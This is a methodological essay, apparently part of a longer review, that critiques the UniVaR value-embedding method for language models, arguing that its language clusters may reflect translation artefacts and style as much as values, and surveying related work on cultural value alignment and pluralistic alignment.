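Any translationese left in the answers could be mistaken for culture. Kunz (2026), in *Dialects of Translationese Shape Language Model Learning*, trained small language models on English machine-translated from 24 languages. Models whose source languages had similar grammar were better at predicting each other's training text, so related languages leave similar traces in English translations. An encoder sensitive to these traces would place answers from related languages close together, much as shared values might, so the language clusters on UniVaR's value map could partly reflect translationese.

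A direct test is to translate a model's English answers into Chinese and back with NLLB-200, then embed them again. The values should stay the same apart from translation errors, so any movement towards the Chinese answers would measure how much translation contributes to the distance between the two sets of answers. The test needs no new answers from any model.

### Retraining a small model

In the last check, the researchers deliberately changed a model, Phi-2, to see how this affected its embeddings. Phi-2 had learned from English data, and they retrained it with direct preference optimization (DPO). DPO uses pairs of answers to the same question and trains the model to make the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one. A setting called β limits how far the model drifts from its starting point, and the researchers set it to 0.01, a low value that allows a lot of drift.

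ChatGLM and SeaLLM generated the answers to ValuePrism questions. Cahyawijaya and colleagues used the Chinese answers as preferred and the English answers as rejected. They then measured the distance from the average of Phi-2's embeddings to the averages for the English and Chinese answers.

| Phi-2 | Distance to English centre | Distance to Chinese centre |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.50 | 9.72 |
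| After 1,000 steps | 3.79 | 9.46 |
| After 3,000 steps | 8.29 | 5.00 |

The embeddings moved in the expected direction, so UniVaR responds to a known change in a model. But the preferred answers differed from the rejected ones in style as well as in values, and Phi-2 could have picked up either. ChatGLM and SeaLLM were also among UniVaR's eight training models, so the encoder had already learned to recognise the Chinese answers that Phi-2 was learning to imitate.

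The paper prints Phi-2's answers to three questions at each stage. In these examples, the distances follow the style of the prose more closely than the opinions, which suggests that style played a large part, though three questions are far too few to settle the matter. The original model said it was not very important that friends and family can rely on it completely. After 1,000 steps it said this was very important, in fluent English, and its answer about honouring traditional practices had become warmer, yet the distance to the Chinese centre had hardly changed. The large move came between 1,000 and 3,000 steps, and by the end Phi-2's English had started to read like a poor translation. For example, its advice on whether to laugh at a friend's unfunny joke includes a sentence that begins "This can promote the promotion of friendship".

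A better version of the experiment would train two copies of Phi-2. The first would learn from the Chinese answers, rewritten in ordinary English with their opinions intact, and the second from translated Chinese answers to questions unrelated to values. If the second copy moved as far as the first, UniVaR would mainly be measuring style.

### CALM's higher score

*CALM* (2026) reuses value identification to benchmark its own system, also called CALM, which beats UniVaR on every measure. The system scores 23.87 percent with nearest neighbours and 23.04 percent with the linear probe, and has the right value ID among its top ten 65.41 percent of the time. It also leads on each of the four question sources. The paper concludes that CALM's encoding of values is "structurally disentangled from non-value factors".

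Accuracy on this test can't support that conclusion, and CALM's design makes it especially doubtful. One of CALM's two cultural channels is meant to capture tone, formality and indirectness, which a value embedding is supposed to discard. Treating these traits as part of culture is reasonable for CALM's purposes, but it means that a system built partly to encode style scores higher than UniVaR on a test of values. The CALM paper doesn't report a score on this test without that channel, so the channel's contribution is unknown. Size may also have helped, since CALM has about 33 billion parameters and UniVaR has 137 million.

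CALM's developers repeated the Europarl check, and CALM scored 7.95 percent on plain text and 15.98 percent in the paraphrase format, slightly lower than UniVaR. A test on LIMA or other non-value questions would have been more informative, but they report none.

### Asking people

None of these checks compares UniVaR's distances with an independent judgement of the answers' content. The paper comes closest with ten pairs of answers that its authors chose and labelled themselves, five to illustrate distant models with different values and five to illustrate close models with shared ones. Some of the labels are generous, such as "freedom of choice" for ChatGPT's English answer about the vaccine.

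The two lists also conflict. ChatGPT in English and ChatGPT in Chinese are among the distant models for the vaccination question and among the close ones for a question about saving Hitler's life. SeaLLM in English and ChatGPT in Indonesian are also on both lists. This makes sense if the lists compare individual answers, but the paper describes the distance between models, which can't be both large and small.

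Human ratings would be a much stronger test. Raters could read pairs of answers without knowing which model or language they came from, and score separately how much the values and the style differ. If UniVaR's distances followed the value ratings even among pairs with similar style, that would be far better evidence that it measures values than any identification score. Bilingual raters could read the original answers, so that translation errors didn't affect their judgement. A few hundred pairs would probably be enough for a first result. The computational controls should not be hard to run either, because Cahyawijaya, Chen and colleagues (2024) have released their training and evaluation scripts.

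## How to compare languages and models, and what this offers pluralistic alignment

### Reading the value map

Cahyawijaya and colleagues present their main findings as a value map. They embed the answers to the four sets of test questions, then use UMAP, a projection method, to reduce each embedding from several hundred numbers to two. Each dot on the map stands for one QA pair. Where many answers in one language have similar embeddings, their dots form a patch.

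UMAP tries to keep neighbours together. For each point, it finds the nearest other points in the full space (15 by default) and links the point to each of them with a weight

w = exp(−(d − ρ)/σ).

Here d is the distance between the two points, ρ is the distance from the first point to its closest neighbour, and σ adjusts to how crowded the space is around the first point. A pair gets a weight of zero if neither point is a near neighbour of the other. UMAP then moves the points in the plane until linked points lie close together and unlinked points lie farther apart.

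Long distances on the map are therefore weak evidence. Suppose the Swahili answers lie 5 units from the Thai answers and 50 units from the Finnish ones, with no direct links between the three groups. All the weights between groups are zero, so the tenfold difference is lost. The groups' positions on the map depend on the starting layout, chance and any chains of links through other languages. The usual starting layout keeps some large-scale structure, so the arrangement isn't random, but it can't support a claim that one language is twice as far away as another, and the axes have no meaning.

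The map is more reliable for showing whether two groups of answers mix or stay separate. For anything else, researchers should compare distances in the full space, as Cahyawijaya and colleagues did for Phi-2. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, print a similar projection of survey answers but draw their conclusions from distances between the full sets of answers. For UniVaR, a table of distances between all 127 value IDs would be easy to produce and more useful than the map.

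### What the map shows

Answers cluster by language more than by model, even though training worked against this. Every value ID had its own label, so training pushed ChatGLM's Chinese answers away from Aya's Chinese answers as well as from Aya's Arabic ones. If Chinese answers from different models still end up together, they must have something in common, which could be values or the traces that NLLB-200 leaves in everything it translates from Chinese.

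Cahyawijaya and colleagues pick out three groups of languages that lie close together. The table adds each language's family and NLLB-200's score for translating it into English, both from the paper's appendix.

| Group | Language families | Score into English (chrF++) |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese, Japanese, Korean | Sino-Tibetan, Japonic, Koreanic | 56.2, 55.1, 56.1 |
| German, French, Spanish | all Indo-European | 67.4, 68.1, 59.1 |
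| Indonesian, Malay, Arabic | Austronesian, Austronesian, Afro-Asiatic | 67.3, 67.8, 65.8 |

English lies fairly far from French, German, Italian and Spanish on the map. The same pattern appears in separate maps for each of the four question sources, so it doesn't depend on one questionnaire.

The evidence is more limited for Malay, Thai, Tagalog, Swahili, Haitian Creole and Quechua because, going by the paper's list of models, only ChatGPT answered in these languages. Malay's position therefore describes one model, and its closeness to Indonesian may partly reflect how ChatGPT tends to answer in both languages.

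Aya and JAIS, which were trained on large amounts of translated text, vary less across languages than the other models. On their poster, Cahyawijaya and colleagues conclude that such models are less relevant to the cultures where people speak those languages. The JAIS result covers only Arabic and English. The Aya result is stronger because it covers 12 languages, and because Aya was one of the training models, so the encoder was trained to tell those 12 apart. A model that learned Hindi and Japanese from translated English would plausibly give much the same advice in both. It would probably also use much the same phrasing, so we can't tell from the map how much of the similarity comes from values.

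### Culture or translation

The researchers attribute the clusters to culture. They write that German, French and Spanish speakers share European values, that Chinese, Japanese and Korean cultures share Confucian and Buddhist values, and that Indonesian, Malay and Arabic cultures share Islamic ones. English-speaking societies also form their own group on the 2023 Inglehart-Welzel map, which the researchers print beside their own map. They attribute this separation to colonisation and mass immigration.

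The comparison is purely visual. The poster claims a "strong correlation" between UniVaR distances and human values, but gives only two example pairs of answers and no correlation coefficient. Inglehart and Welzel also place countries on two named axes, so Spain and Mexico have separate positions, while UniVaR has one region for Spanish. Their map puts Germany in Protestant Europe and France and Spain in Catholic Europe, so UniVaR's European cluster spans both groups. The English-speaking countries form a separate group on their map, but it is next to Europe rather than far from it.

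Translation is a simpler explanation for the position of English. English answers are the only ones that were not translated. If translation leaves any trace that UniVaR can detect, English should stand apart from the other languages whatever values the answers express.

Translation could also help explain the other clusters. Chinese, Japanese and Korean have almost the same translation score, so their English translations may be flawed to a similar degree. German, French and Spanish are related, and Kunz's experiments suggest that languages with similar grammar leave similar traces in English.

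Neither explanation accounts for all the clusters. German and Indonesian have nearly identical scores, 67.4 and 67.3, but belong to different clusters. Cahyawijaya and colleagues point out that Indonesian and Arabic aren't related, so the cluster containing both is the paper's best evidence that culture matters. Chinese isn't related to Japanese or Korean either, although both have borrowed many Chinese words. Most likely, culture and translation both contribute, in unknown proportions.

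A regression over pairs of languages could estimate the proportions:

D(UniVaR) = β₀ + β₁ D(values) + β₂ D(grammar) + β₃ D(translation quality) + error.

Each D is a difference between two languages. D(values) would come from World Values Survey answers in the countries where those languages are spoken. If β₁ stayed well above zero with the other terms included, that would support the cultural explanation. The 25 languages give 300 pairs, but each language appears in 24 of them, so the significance test should shuffle whole languages rather than treat the pairs as independent.

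A few languages could help separate the effects of culture, grammar and translation quality. Finnish and Swedish are unrelated languages from similar societies, so they should lie close together if culture matters most, but not if grammar does. Tagalog and Indonesian allow the opposite comparison, because the languages are related but most Filipinos are Catholic and most Indonesians are Muslim. Thai has a translation score of 56.8, so if translation quality matters most, Thai answers should lie closer to the Chinese, Japanese and Korean ones. Translating the same answers with a second system and redrawing the map should also weaken or move any clusters that come from NLLB-200's particular errors.

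### Two pairs of answers

The paper's appendix includes some of the answers behind these distances. Its example of contrasting values is a question about whether to take an experimental vaccine. The researchers see freedom of choice in ChatGPT's English answer and social responsibility in its Chinese one.

The second label fits no better than the first. The Chinese answer recommends vaccination because it can prevent some diseases, and it doesn't mention protecting other people. It also doesn't address the word "experimental", which NLLB-200 may have dropped when translating the question. The English answer suggests seeing a health professional instead of making a recommendation, while the Chinese answer suggests it after recommending vaccination.

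When a chatbot says "consult a professional", the advice may only reflect a developer's policy. From a friend, the same advice might show trust in expertise, or respect for the other person's right to decide. The developer's policy does rest on values, such as caution, and it fits the paper's broad definition of values, but it has little to do with whether individual freedom matters more than public health.

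A simple check would be to ask an uncontroversial medical question, such as whether to put ice on a sprained ankle. If ChatGPT still defers to professionals in English and gives direct advice in Chinese, the contrast is about medical caution. That would still matter to users, because people asking in Chinese would get medical recommendations that people asking in English don't. UniVaR could be useful for finding such differences even when it labels them wrongly.

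The researchers say ChatGPT's English and Chinese answers share a value, "Historical Awareness and Justice", on whether to save Adolf Hitler from death, knowing what he would go on to do. Both answers condemn Hitler's crimes. But the English one warns that saving him could change history unpredictably and might not turn out well, while the Chinese one refuses to support violence against anyone, as if the question had been whether to kill him. A reader looking for a contrast could easily have labelled this pair "consequences versus non-violence".

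Another pair of answers in the appendix contradicts the common view of an individualist West and a collectivist East. Asked about giving all one's money to a noble cause, SeaLLM in English praises the concern for others, while ChatGLM in Chinese advises keeping a financial safety net. The researchers label the first answer social responsibility and the second personal security. Single examples can be found both for and against the common view, so they can't establish what a cluster has in common.

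### Language as a stand-in for culture

Even if the clusters reflect values, they may not be the values of the people who speak the language. Cahyawijaya and colleagues use language as a proxy for culture, but they acknowledge in a footnote that using a culture's dominant language doesn't guarantee an accurate picture of that culture, and that current models lean towards English-speaking cultures.

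Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale (2025), in *Multilingual != Multicultural*, tested the proxy against survey data. They prompted three of Google's Gemma models and three OpenAI models in English, Danish, Dutch or Portuguese, asking them to imagine surveying random people on a topic, without naming a country. They then correlated the share of imagined respondents in favour of each topic with the real share from the World Values Survey and its European counterpart.

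The best correlations were only around 0.4. Five of the six models matched American opinion better than local opinion in Dutch, three did in Danish, and none did in Portuguese. Danish and Dutch should be easy cases because each is spoken mainly in one country, so a prompt in the local language clearly isn't enough to get local values. Portuguese raises a different problem, because Portugal and Brazil have distinct value patterns and the language doesn't indicate which one a user would want.

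Better language skills didn't reliably improve a model's match with local values. The match improved as the Gemma models got better at a language, but for OpenAI's models this held only in English, and in Dutch the match got worse. A model's consistency across repeated questions predicted the match better than its language skills did.

Other tests of the proxy give mixed results. *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) reports that prompting in a country's own language usually brings models closer to its survey scores, with some exceptions. But the models' scores for different countries all clustered near the middle of the scales, far from the real scores. Fluency doesn't guarantee cultural knowledge either. *MSQA* (2026), a benchmark of 1,064 questions written from local sources in 11 language groups, found that strong multilingual models can still do much worse on local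 facts. *CultureScope* (2025) found for Spanish and Chinese that cultural ability depends on cultural knowledge as well as command of the language.

These findings are compatible with UniVaR's map, because a model can answer differently in Danish and in English without its Danish answers resembling what Danes think.

The differences also need to be larger than the noise. Khan and colleagues gave five leading models 180 opinion questions and changed only the order of the options, or whether the model replied with a number or with words. The resulting shifts often exceeded the typical difference between countries in the human data. UniVaR avoids this particular problem by using free-text answers, but it doesn't report how far a value ID's average embedding moves when the test questions are reworded. Without that figure, it is hard to say which gaps between languages are large.

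### A map anchored in human answers

A map that includes people can show whether a model resembles them. In *Do LLMs Have Values?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) took about 95,000 respondents to the latest wave of the World Values Survey and converted each person's answers into scores on Schwartz's ten values. They fitted a UMAP map to these human scores, then placed 106 models on it. Each model answered 242 survey items in 625 contexts, which varied factors such as economic conditions and social norms.

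They also measured distances in the original ten dimensions, so their main result doesn't depend on the map. They used the Wasserstein distance, which compares both the averages and the spreads of two groups. The two most different national groups in the survey were 0.484 apart, and most models were further than that from their closest country. About 92 percent of the squared distance came from a shift in the average. The answers of 11 of the 21 representative models also varied less than those of any national group.

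The size of the gap depends on how the researchers assigned survey items to Schwartz's values, since the World Values Survey wasn't built to measure them. It is also a little odd to compare the spread of one model's answers across contexts with the spread of answers across different people. Still, a gap this large makes it risky to describe any model's answers as "Chinese values" or "European values" without checking them against human data.

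Zhang and colleagues used mostly English prompts, so they can't say whether changing the language would bring a model closer to the people who speak it. Combining their map with UniVaR's 25 languages would answer this. If m(zh) and m(en) are a model's average scores when it answers in Chinese and English, and h is the average for respondents in China, then the switch to Chinese helps when

‖m(zh) − h‖ < ‖m(en) − h‖.

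If the distance fell from 0.9 to 0.8, language would have moved the model in the right direction, but the remaining gap would still be large compared with the differences between countries. UniVaR can detect that m(zh) and m(en) differ, but it has no h. Embedding human answers with UniVaR wouldn't easily supply one, because UniVaR was trained from a general sentence encoder using only answers from language models, so it might separate people from models by how they write.

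### What pluralistic alignment could use

For Overton pluralism, developers need a set of reasonable answers to each question. To find candidates, they could gather answers from many models and languages, embed them with UniVaR and pick a few that lie far apart. This would be quicker than reading thousands of near-duplicates, but some of the chosen answers would differ only in style, and the method would miss any view that no model expresses.

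Steerable pluralism requires a target that a user or developer can specify. UniVaR can use a set of example answers as a target and measure the distance to it, as in the Phi-2 experiment, but it can't accept an instruction such as "more benevolence". *VALUEFLOW* is much better suited to such instructions because it covers 32 named values, duties and rights, with four target intensities from strongly rejecting a value to strongly valuing it. A judge model ranks each response against texts of known intensity to check whether the steering worked.

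The ten models tested in *VALUEFLOW* responded very differently to prompts meant to shift their values. Grok-4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash shifted a lot, including away from benevolence when told to reject it, while Phi-4 and Claude 4 Sonnet hardly moved on such prosocial values. Conformity was hard to change in either direction. When a prompt combined five values, the one with the strongest positive target tended to dominate the response, so a user who asks for a balance of values may not get one.

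*VALUEFLOW* also includes a text encoder, HiVES, which learned from texts labelled with named values. HiVES was over 20 percent better than UniVaR at ranking pairs of texts by how closely related their values are, and its similarities correlated over 50 percent better with the labels. The test favours HiVES because it uses the same kind of labels that HiVES learned from, but it still suggests that HiVES is the better choice for anyone who wants distances to follow named values.

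Distributional pluralism depends on data about a population, which UniVaR lacks. National averages are crude data, because people within a country disagree. In *DVMap*, Zhu, Ren and colleagues (2026) replace national labels with detailed demographic groups. They searched the World Values Survey for groups whose members largely agree, and used 56,152 examples to train a small model, Qwen3-8B, to predict a group's values from its demographic profile. On groups held out from training, the trained model was right 48.6 percent of the time, compared with 45.1 percent for the much larger DeepSeek-v3.2.

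This is a finer target than a language or a country, but it still isn't a distribution. Selecting groups that agree leaves out much of the disagreement that distributional pluralism is supposed to preserve. *DVMap* acknowledges that its profiles capture the typical answers of social groups rather than individuals, and that the survey may under-represent marginalised communities. *VALUEFLOW* has a similar limitation because it scores its predictions of demographic groups' opinions against each group's most common answer. If 60 percent of a group favours a policy, a model that favours it every time gets a full score, even though it never represents the other 40 percent.

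UniVaR's most practical use is probably to detect drift in a model's values. Zhang and colleagues found that value profiles shift between successive releases of the same model family, so developers have a reason to check each release. They could put the same questions to the old and new versions in every language and compare the average embeddings. Running the old version twice would show how much movement to expect by chance. If those two runs differed by 0.3 and the new version's Korean answers had moved by 2.1, someone who reads Korean should look at the answers. The cause might be a change in formatting, but the check takes little effort and could reveal changes that a fixed list of named values would miss.

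Developers cannot decide whose values a model should follow from measurements alone. A developer with perfect data on Portugal and Brazil would still have to choose which country's opinions to reflect when someone writes in Portuguese without saying where they live. They would also have to decide how much weight to give minorities in both countries, and whether to match public opinion at all on questions where the majority would deny other people their rights.
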